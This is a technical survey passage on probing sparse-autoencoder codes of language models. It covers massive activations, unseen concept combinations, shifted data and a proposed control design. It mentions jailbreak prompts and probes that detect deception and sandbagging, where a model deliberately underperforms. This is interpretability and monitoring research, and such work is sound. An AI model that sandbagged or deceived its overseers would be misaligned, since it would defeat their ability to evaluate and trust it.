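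The sideways parts of the two tilted units cancel. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the units can tilt in many directions, so each run finds a different set. Removing one unit of the pair leaves the other's sideways part as an error of 0.67, which is why these units look so important. The top-k rule counts active units and ignores their size, so it does not favor the single aligned unit when there is room for both tilted ones. An L1 penalty does favor the aligned unit, because the tilted pair has a total magnitude of 1.67 instead of 1. Adding such a penalty to top-k SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 units that recurred across runs from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction.

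The same direction distorts reconstruction scores. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The paper's remedy is to remove that direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 units that recurred rose with this change from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

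This had little effect on k-sparse probing. On four text classification tasks, the scores of 20-unit probes changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model, although individual results changed by up to 3.13 points. A probe picks units by how well they track the label, and the tilted units make up only about 1 percent of the code, so it can usually avoid them. The effect was also absent in the two Gemma models, where 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 units recurred without correction. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the k-sparse results on Gemma-2-2B. However, the probing scores barely reflected the problem even in several other models where it had made the most important units irreproducible.

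Correcting for massive activations doesn't make the whole code reproducible, since the share of all units that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that only about 30 percent of units were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B. It cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) as well, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of units largely recur even when the individual units do not. If a label's signal lies in such a subspace, two SAEs trained on the same data could both preserve it but divide it among their units differently. A probe that reads the whole group would then do about equally well on both codes, while a 1-sparse probe might succeed on one and fail on the other.

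## Probing on unseen combinations and shifted data

When training and test texts come from the same source, a probe scores better by using features that happen to correlate with the label. Suppose the harmless requests in a dataset include questions and the harmful ones are all commands. A probe that partly detects question marks will score well on new texts from that dataset, so testing it on more of them won't reveal the mistake. In a 2025 post about probing at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call such patterns spurious correlations. A probe stops learning noise once it has enough examples, but more examples from the same source only reinforce spurious correlations.

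A probe that relies on a spurious correlation makes errors when the background changes. Distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test data, is therefore the best test of whether a sparse code separates signal from background. If the code gives a concept its own unit, a probe on that unit should keep working whatever else the input contains, but if the code only rearranges the activation, the probe should have much the same trouble as a dense probe.

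### Three concepts with one pair withheld

A probe can be perfect in training and still fail on a new combination of concepts. This can happen in the layer with two units and three concepts, whose directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ lie 120 degrees apart. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study a case of this kind. Every training input contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and every test input contains the unseen pair, concepts 1 and 3. The amounts are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is whether the amount of concept 1 exceeds one half.

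To fit the training data, a linear probe needs weights $b$ that read concept 1 and ignore concept 2, so $b \cdot w_1 = 1$ and $b \cdot w_2 = 0$. The only solution is $b = (1,\ 1/\sqrt3)$. Because the three directions cancel when added, $b \cdot w_3$ has to be $-1$, and the score on any input is

$$b \cdot y = z_1 - z_3.$$

The probe predicts the label when this exceeds one half. Concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in training, so the second term does not reduce accuracy there, and the probe makes no errors. In the test, an input with $z = (1,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ scores 0.2, so the probe misses it. The probe produces no false positives, but it detects only a quarter of the inputs with the label, for an accuracy of 62.5 percent.

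The damage depends on how strongly concept 3 interferes. If a full amount of it lowers the score by $c$, where $c$ is 1 in this layer, the accuracy on the unseen pair is

$$1 - \frac{c}{2} \ \text{ for } c \le \tfrac12, \qquad \frac12 + \frac{1}{8c} \ \text{ for } c \ge \tfrac12.$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the same accuracy from areas in the activation space, and their simulations agree with it. In their version, concept 1's direction is twice as long as the other concepts' directions, so with angles of 120 degrees, $c$ is one half and the accuracy is 75 percent.

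Given the right directions, a search for the sparsest code recovers $(1,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ exactly, and a probe on the first unit then classifies the input correctly. But a probe trained on all three units may not learn to rely on the first unit alone, and may still misclassify the input. In training, concept 3 occurs only in inputs whose answer is "no", so the probe can give that concept's unit a negative weight without making any training errors. (Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the shortcut as tracking concept 2. Here, concept 2 is present in every training input, so its presence doesn't help predict the label.)

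### Simulations with known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 concepts, at most ten active at a time. They set the number of units by the compressed-sensing rule, which gave 47 units for 100 concepts, and trained on 5,000 activations. They tested on combinations of concepts that they had excluded from training.

They compared a probe on the dense activation with probes on six codes. Four of the codes came from different SAE designs, and two came from a separate search for each input. One of those two used the true dictionary, and the other used a dictionary learned by the classical method, as in their tests on real activations. The true dictionary is available only in a simulation, so the code found with it serves as an upper limit.

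One measure was the accuracy of a logistic classifier trained on each code. Another was the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), the average correlation between each unit and the true concept paired with it, using the pairing that makes this average highest. An MCC of 1 means the code has recovered every concept up to order and scale.

With the true dictionary, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed near 0.97 at every size, so sparse codes can generalize to new combinations. With a learned dictionary, accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the dense probe, which made more than twice as many errors. The gap was wider in separate runs with 100 concepts, at 0.88 compared with 0.68. These are the clearest gains from sparse coding over a dense probe in the experiments discussed so far, and they appear where the overlap argument predicts them.

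The learned dictionary's advantage holds only up to a limit, though, which the paper gives as 500 concepts in one place and 1,000 in another. Beyond that the dense probe does better, and language models presumably store far more than 1,000 concepts. At 10,000 concepts the dictionary's MCC was only about 0.3. Its recovery was about equally poor on familiar and unseen combinations, so the dictionary had failed in general.

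With the true dictionary, the paper reports that the search recovers concepts with an MCC of at least 0.95 alongside results for familiar combinations, and at least 0.83 in a statement about unseen ones. If the type of combination explains the difference, recovery was somewhat worse on unseen combinations, even though label accuracy hardly fell.

SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the dense activation at any size, and their MCC mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. When the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 activations, top-k and ReLU SAEs leveled off at an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45, and SAEs with learned thresholds got worse. The classical method rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 within the first 1,000 activations.

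This test may be harder for SAEs than real use. The simulated SAEs learned from the same restricted combinations as the probe, while researchers train SAEs for language models on very large amounts of general text. That text probably contains many combinations that are missing from a small labeled dataset.

The dense results also show that a linear readout can predict one label well while recovering the full set of concepts poorly. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a linear readout for every concept at once, its MCC fell to 0.07 at 10,000 concepts, but it still had an AUC of about 0.93 on unseen combinations for the single label in the test. The average-case calculation for random directions gave the same contrast.

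### Wrong directions or a poor encoder?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions or because its encoder turns on the wrong units. To tell these apart, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the best code for each input. If the encoder were the problem, the search should have corrected the code.

In most cases it didn't. The MCC was roughly 0.15 to 0.4 with either method, while the search reached 0.75 to 0.95 when it used a dictionary from the classical method. Neither varying the strength of the sparsity penalty nor correcting the lengths of the SAE's directions, which were already about right, closed much of the gap. The directions were wrong, and at 5,000 concepts the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and the classical method.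 When ten concepts were active, a ReLU SAE turned on about 120 units, of which about one was correct.

The top-k SAE complicates this account. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and a search using its dictionary had an MCC of 0.87 on unseen combinations. In the runs with more data, the same design with its own encoder leveled off at an MCC of no more than 0.45. If those figures are comparable, the encoder was weaker than the dictionary in this case.

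An experiment with three concepts also suggests that the encoder contributes to the failures. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The SAE then recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the training pairs, but wrongly assigned every input from the withheld pair to a combination it had seen before. So bad directions seem to explain the failures at large scale, but an encoder can also learn to rely on which concepts usually occur together. Training combinations can affect a search only through the dictionary.

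The SAE's dictionary was still a useful starting point. For 100 concepts, the classical method reached an MCC of 0.94 within five rounds when it started from the top-k SAE's directions, but needed about 50 when it started from random ones. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 concepts.

### Detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts

Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to do best on shifted data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful units would have less opportunity to learn spurious correlations than a dense one. They tested this by using probes to detect harmful user requests from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

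The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The researchers put some harmful prompts inside *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only for a word count. The shifted test used other datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but aren't. It also used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from training, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 shifted test prompts.

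The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single SAE unit could not fit the training data. With about 20 units, an SAE probe was nearly perfect on new prompts from the training sources but distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

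Limiting the probe to a few units can't explain the whole gap, because Smith and colleagues also trained unrestricted linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how far these fell below the probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts, same sources | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Same SAE, further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

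For the published SAE, the loss was barely noticeable on the ordinary test set of familiar prompts but about 27 times as large on shifted prompts. If these are AUC scores, the original probe ranked a harmless shifted prompt above a harmful one in fewer than 1 of every 1,000 comparisons, and the probe on the reconstruction did so in nearly 50. The SAE apparently discards information that the probe needs on new prompts but can replace with other cues on familiar ones. The reconstructions may also be worse for unusual prompts, since jailbreaks look little like ordinary text.

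The experiment had little chance of favoring the sparse code. The dense probe's AUC was above 0.999, so SAE probes could do worse but hardly better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE units to find several spurious correlations, which they removed before the comparison. One unit responded to question marks and separated the two datasets especially well because only Alpaca contained questions. They acknowledge that without this cleaning the dense probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalized less well. They also think that other methods could have found these flaws, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with a dense probe.

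Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the SAE probes' weakness. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent those concepts poorly or miss some of them. The SAE may also represent spurious cues as cleanly as the real signal, in which case making a probe sparse would not particularly favor the signal. They suspect a mixture of these.

### Dense probes can fail too

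Dense probes do not typically transfer near-perfectly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tested probes for harmful requests across four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, a problem that doesn't show up in AUC.

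Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found larger drops. They trained dense probes on role-playing scenarios to tell deceptive from honest answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them on three other datasets. The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

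The information was still present, but the original probe had weighted the wrong directions. Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the directions in which they varied most, and trained probes in that space on each test dataset's own labels. These probes had AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950. Yoo and Skapars then looked for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer. They added one component at a time according to its score on labeled test-domain examples, and scored the result on examples left out of the search. They also had a language model describe each component from its most extreme examples and judge whether it was likely to generalize, which requires no data from the new domain.

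| Directions the probe could use | Insider trading (harder dataset) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

These results support half of the case for sparse codes. Background misled the dense probe, and removing the right components from its input restored much of the lost accuracy. But principal components are a rotation of the standardized activation, dense and no wider than the original, so the gain came from selecting directions and did not require sparse activity. The right components were also hard to identify. Those with the most variance transferred far worse on these two datasets, and those the original probe relied on most did no better than the whole activation. The last row is an upper limit because its selection used labels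 from the new domain. The whole study covers one model and one training dataset.

### How much should one task count?

After their results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They describe the probing experiment as discouraging but not enough on its own to justify that decision. They also cite other failures, including a result from Apollo Research in which dense probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

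Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in an exchange he copied into the post's comments. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, sparse probes on it might not generalize much better than dense probes. He thought the experiment tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, a question that is not specific to SAEs. In his view, a negative result should therefore lower expectations for all interpretability methods in this setting, where he saw no strong reason to expect them to help.

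Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and the known flaws of SAEs, not this task alone. He said his team disagreed about how much weight the task deserved. He would have been satisfied with SAE probes that came close to dense ones, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He argued that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about, such as this one.

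The three-concept case supports Marks's objection about sparse probes, since a probe on a perfect code can still give weight to a concept that happened to be absent whenever the answer was "yes". But the objection does not apply to the probes on reconstructions, which could use every direction the SAE preserved and still did worse on shifted prompts. At least that part of the gap therefore comes from the SAE.

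Marks prefers tests in which people use their understanding of the units to decide which ones a probe may use. He and his colleagues did this with short biographies in which gender was correlated with profession, removing gender-related units from a classifier without labels that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words later proved to work well on that task too. Yoo and Skapars similarly select principal components by their descriptions, so even this use may not need a sparse code.

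Another reader of the post questioned the labels, suggesting that an SAE unit might track the model's internal concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A dense probe would fit the datasets' labels better because it was trained on them. The reader proposed predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

### No test of unseen combinations in real text

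Smith and colleagues' shifted prompts introduced new datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks together, so a probe could fail on them because the material was unfamiliar rather than because familiar concepts appeared in a new combination. The altered texts in Kantamneni and colleagues' shift experiments have the same limitation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld combinations of concepts, but only in simulations, and used ordinary test sets for their probes on real language models. They note that no public benchmark withholds such combinations in natural language. None seems to have come out since, though a small one would be easy to miss.

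Withholding a pair of concepts from a probe's training texts is fairly easy if the texts have labels for both. Withholding the pair from the SAE is much harder, because it requires removing every text with that pair from the SAE's training data and retraining the SAE. Without that step, a benchmark could show whether a probe on the code generalizes to a new combination, but not whether the SAE does.

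## How to test whether a decoding gain reflects real structure

When a probe does better on an SAE's code than on the activation, the cause could be the code's sparsity, its extra units, its learned directions or a weak baseline. An experiment on one layer of a frozen language model could distinguish these causes by varying one at a time.

### Eight codes from one layer

The experiment needs codes that differ in three respects: whether most units are zero, whether the code is as wide as the activation or much wider, and whether its directions come from training or from a random number generator. That makes eight codes. For a layer with 2,304 units, such as those of Gemma-2-2B, the steps are:

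1. Train two top-k SAEs on unlabeled text, one with $m = d$ (2,304 units) and one with $m = 16d$ (36,864 units), both with 64 active units per input.
2. Draw two sets of random directions with the same sizes and lengths.
3. Compute every direction's weighted sum for each labeled text. For the sparse code, keep the 64 largest sums and set the rest to zero. For the dense code, keep all the sums but halve the negative ones.
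4. Train the same probes on all eight codes and on the original activation.

Halving the negative sums makes the dense code non-linear but creates no zeros. Without this non-linear step, the code's extra units would be useless to a linear probe.

Each sparse code has a dense partner with the same directions, so the two differ only in how they process the sums. Because SAE training fits the directions to the top-k rule, this dense partner may not be the best dense code of its width. A separately trained dense autoencoder is a useful extra check, but reconstruction alone does little to determine which directions it learns.

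When the code gets wider, the number of active units and their share of the code can't both stay the same. Sixty-four active units are 2.8 percent of the narrow code but only 0.17 percent of the wide one, where 2.8 percent would be 1,024 units. The wide sparse codes should therefore be tested with 64 active units and again with 1,024.

Everything else has to match across codes, including the texts and the way tokens are combined, ideally with results for both an attention probe and the last token. Each code also needs the same number of candidate settings. If validation data is used to choose between 64 and 1,024 active units for a sparse code, the dense code needs an equivalent choice. Each code should be tested with both L2-penalized and L1-penalized probes, because the two benefit from different properties of a code.

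### Reading an invented result

Suppose an L1 probe trained on 50 examples per class gets 70 percent of test texts right on the original activation. These are invented accuracies for the eight codes:

| Code (invented accuracies, in percent) | $m = d$ | $m = 16d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, dense | 70 | 73 |
| Random directions, sparse | 66 | 71 |
| Learned directions, dense | 75 | 79 |
| Learned directions, sparse | 79 | 86 |

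The usual comparison is between the wide SAE code (86) and the original activation (70), a gain of 16 points. The other cells break down this gain. Widening a dense random code adds 3 points (70 to 73) without sparsity or learning. Replacing the random directions with learned ones adds 6 (73 to 79), and setting most units to zero adds the last 7 (79 to 86).

The breakdown, including the share of the gain due to width, depends on the order of the steps here because a learned sparse code gains more from extra units than a dense random one does. If we start at $m = d$, the learned directions add 5 points, the zeros add 4 and the extra width adds 7.

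For the claim that sparsity helps before any expansion, the relevant cells are the two learned codes at $m = d$, where the zeros add 4 points (75 to 79). With random directions, the same operation costs 4 points (70 to 66). The contrast between these two effects is

$$(79 - 75) - (66 - 70) = 8,$$

and it is 9 in the wide column. A positive value means that setting units to zero works better when the directions fit the data, as the case for separation requires. If the learned sparse code had scored only 70 at $m = d$ and 73 at $m = 16d$, the same as the dense random codes, added width would have been enough to explain the gain.

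Detecting a small difference in accuracy between probes requires testing them on many labels. If two probes disagree on 10% of 1,000 test texts, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Averaging over 100 independent labels would reduce that to about 0.1 points.

### Labels with no meaning

A probe can score well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and using that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these *control labels* only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

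They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, and an untrained network that takes ELMo's word vectors as input:

| Representation and probe | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, one-hidden-layer network | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3% | 20.6 |

Probes on the trained second layer and the untrained network have nearly the same accuracy, but their selectivity differs by almost 11 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relies much more on recognizing words.

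The experiment with eight codes compares the wide sparse code's gain over its dense partner on real labels with its gain on control labels. If both gains are 7 points, the sparse code's selectivity is no higher than its partner's, and easier memorization is enough to explain the result.

When each input is a different text, a random label per text won't work, because nothing learned in training could carry over to the test set. The control labels must follow something recurring that a probe might exploit, such as text length or source. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. States early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at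 the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

Control labels can make a sparse code look unselective because it separates words well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed for random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An SAE code with one unit per word would also look unselective, because a linear probe could give each word's unit the weight for its random tag and get every label right.

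### Counting the effort as well as the errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data or how complex a probe it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining after each block. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

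$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits with either representation. With a sparse code, the probe typically assigns the correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, so these blocks take 97 and 91 bits. With a dense code, the probability is typically only 0.6 in the second block, which takes 221 bits, but it reaches 0.9 in the third. The totals are 288 bits for the sparse code and 412 for the dense code, although the final probes are equally good.

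In Voita and Titov's tests on ELMo's word vectors, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent). Description length, measured with the online code, was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by description length did not.

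The other method, the *variational code*, directly measures how many bits are needed to describe the probe's weights. Its penalty removes whole units from the probe, so it should give shorter codelengths for representations whose axes line up with the label. The online code with an L2 probe does not have this bias.

Measuring the gain at several training set sizes helps identify its cause. In the earlier example with 1,000 background units, cutting the background to 10 units raises accuracy by 24 points with 10 examples per class, 18 points with 100, 5 points with 1,000 and less than 1 point with 10,000. This shrinking gap fits the noise argument, whereas a gap that levels off above zero would fit the overlap argument or a dense probe that is never given the right tokens. If the dense probe overtakes the sparse one with more examples, the sparse code has probably lost information about the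 label.

### Disturbing the code

Randomly rotating the finished code should not change an L2 probe's predictions, so any change indicates a mistake in the pipeline. The most likely mistake is rescaling each unit to the same variance after the rotation instead of before it. If an L1 or k-sparse probe still does better on the rotated code than on the dense code, the remaining advantage can't come from aligned axes.

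Shuffling the units separately for each text keeps the number of active units and their sizes but destroys the record of which units they are. With balanced classes, a probe should then be right half the time. If it does better, it is reading something like text length, since longer texts turn on more units when a researcher pools over tokens. (Applying one fixed shuffle to all texts would only rename the units.)

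Researchers can also add background, for instance by attaching a sentence on an unrelated topic to every text, with topics assigned independently of the label. If the sparse code separates signal from background, probes on it should lose less accuracy than probes on its dense partner. One or two topics would make the test too easy, because a dense linear probe can ignore them by making its weights orthogonal to a few extra directions. The test is harder with many topics and few training examples, or when the test texts contain topics absent from the training data. Researchers also know which units respond to the added topics, so they can check whether the probe gives those units any weight.

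The test should repeat the whole experiment with newly trained SAEs, new random directions and new training splits, because a single SAE can produce a gain by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), five reruns of the benchmark on one published SAE with 16,000 units changed its single-unit probing accuracy of 0.763 by only about 0.001, but these reruns don't show how a newly trained SAE would score.

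### Decoded but unused

Passing all of these tests would still not show that the network uses what the probe decodes. Suppose a layer stores the label in its first unit and something else in its second, and the next layer takes input only from the second. A probe on the first unit is always right, but deleting that unit does not change the network's output.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, list four things researchers try to establish before they say that a neural response $r$ represents a feature $s$. The response should be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, which means that later processes use the information. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity measured in bits, they define

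$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}.$$

A decoder's score approximates only sensitivity. An activation that records four independent yes/no facts has a sensitivity of 1 to each fact but a specificity of 1/4. Lossless recoding changes neither number for the whole code, though a single unit of the new code may have a specificity of 1. Discarding three of the facts would raise the whole code's specificity for the remaining fact to 1, so higher specificity alone doesn't show whether the other facts were separated out or discarded.

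To find out whether the network uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit and watch the output. The edit should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ the code and $z'$ the edited code, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edited activation as

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Putting the edited reconstruction in place of $h$ would also remove the error, and the output might change for that reason.

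Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences that mention two people and repeat one of the names. GPT-2 small should complete each sentence with the other name. They replaced activations with SAE reconstructions to test whether the reconstructions were sufficient for the task. They also replaced activations with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the model can still do the task, the error contains information the network uses. This second test would be a good way to follow up Bricken and colleagues' finding that a probe on the error alone did about as well as one on the code.

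For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries from the known names and their order. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task let them edit names and positions about as effectively as these dictionaries.

A successful edit can also mislead, because it may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample of this kind from 2024. Suppose one unit tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, and another affects the output but is zero on every input. An input with the concept has the activation $(1, 0)$, and one without it has $(0, 0)$. Copying the component along $(1, 1)$ from the first input to the second produces $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second unit is now active and changes the output, although it never carried the concept before the edit.

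### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

An edit should change the intended concept without disturbing others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this with entities that have several known attributes, such as cities with a country, a language and a continent. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about which continent Paris is in, and replaces the values of the units thought to encode the continent with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still answer "French" to a prompt about the language people speak in Paris.

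*Cause* is the share of edits that change the target attribute to the new value, and *isolation* is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their mean:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac12\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation}).$$

An edit that does nothing scores close to 0.5, because its isolation score is nearly 1 and its cause score is nearly 0. An edit that swaps every attribute at once also scores about 0.5, because its isolation score is nearly 0 and its cause score is nearly 1. Scores therefore mean little unless they are well above 0.5.

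*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports scores on Gemma-2-2B for its own method, BeFOND, which searches for each input's code step by step instead of computing it in one pass. With about 524,000 units, BeFOND scored 0.800 for cause and 0.854 for isolation, averaging 0.827. A BatchTopK SAE of the same width, trained on the same 50 million tokens, scored 0.719 and 0.776, averaging 0.748. Google's published SAE of that width averaged 0.756 after training on 8 billion tokens. BeFOND led the best of the other newly trained codes by 7.9 points on this benchmark but by only 1.5 points in single-unit probing accuracy, so a small difference in decoding can accompany a much larger one in control.

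Some damage to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measurably change its probing scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffling the dictionary so that each unit had another unit's direction left the probing scores within the noise, because a probe uses the units' activations but not their directions. The same shuffle made the RAVEL score collapse. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard suite for comparing SAEs, includes both tests, so researchers can run them together.

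High RAVEL scores don't require sparsity, however. In Huang and colleagues' original comparison on Llama2-7B, the best method used attribute labels to learn a rotation of the dense activation. It beat an SAE with four times as many units as the activation. The SAE was at a disadvantage because it learned its directions without those labels and because its reconstruction introduced error, while a rotation preserves all the information in the activation.

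Even when the effects of two edits add up, each edit still needs to be checked for side effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed two units at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. But single edits often affected unrelated concepts too, so units can be unselective even when their effects don't interfere with each other.

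### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the result each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies. "Gain" means an advantage for the sparse code unless the row names another comparison.

| Test | Real separation | Aligned axes only | Added width only | Probe or pooling artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe, few examples, learned sparse against learned dense at equal width | Gain | None | None | None once conditions match |
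| L1 probe, learned dense against random dense | Possible gain | Gain | None | None |
| Random dense code, $m = 16d$ against $m = d$ | None needed | None | The full gain | None |
| Control labels | Gain mainly on real labels | Gain mainly on real labels | Similar gain on both | Gain on labels tied to the artefact |
| More training examples | Gap closes (noise) or stays (overlap) | Gap closes | Gap stays or grows | Gap stays |
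| Rotating the code, L1 probe | Part of the gain survives | Gain disappears | Gain survives | Gain survives |
| Shuffling units for each text | Chance | Chance | Chance | Can exceed chance |
| Added background | Smaller loss with either penalty | Smaller loss with L1 only | Same loss as a dense code of equal width | Same loss once conditions match |
| RAVEL edits | Higher cause and isolation | Higher cause and isolation | No improvement | No improvement |

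Separation and aligned axes are the hardest explanations to tell apart because they predict the same results for control labels and RAVEL edits. A code could do well on both tests without having removed any background. An L2 probe at equal width distinguishes the two explanations best, because aligned axes don't help it. The overlap argument predicts a gain on this probe mainly at $m = 16d$, where the code has room for more concepts, so finding no gain at $m = d$ would count against the noise argument but not against the overlap argument.

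### Which parts researchers have already tried

Mueller and colleagues came closest to a full set of controls on SAE codes. They included a randomly initialized SAE and the network's own neurons, trained with three seeds, varied how strongly two concepts were correlated, and tested edits as well as probes. But they had no dense code as wide as the SAE's and didn't use control labels or rotate the code.

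Asghari and colleagues crossed sparsity with about nine widths, but they compared layers trained on the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the amount of training data and used an attention probe on the dense representations, but did not include a dense code of equal width. Korznikov and colleagues supplied the random dictionaries. The work on selectivity and description length used dense representations from before SAEs were common.

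None of these studies independently varies sparsity, width and the source of the directions on frozen activations, or adds rotation, control labels and edits to such a comparison. Much of the wide half would take little compute, because published SAEs provide the learned directions and the dense counterpart needs only the same sums without the threshold. The narrow half requires new SAEs with $m = d$, since published ones are usually much wider than the activation.
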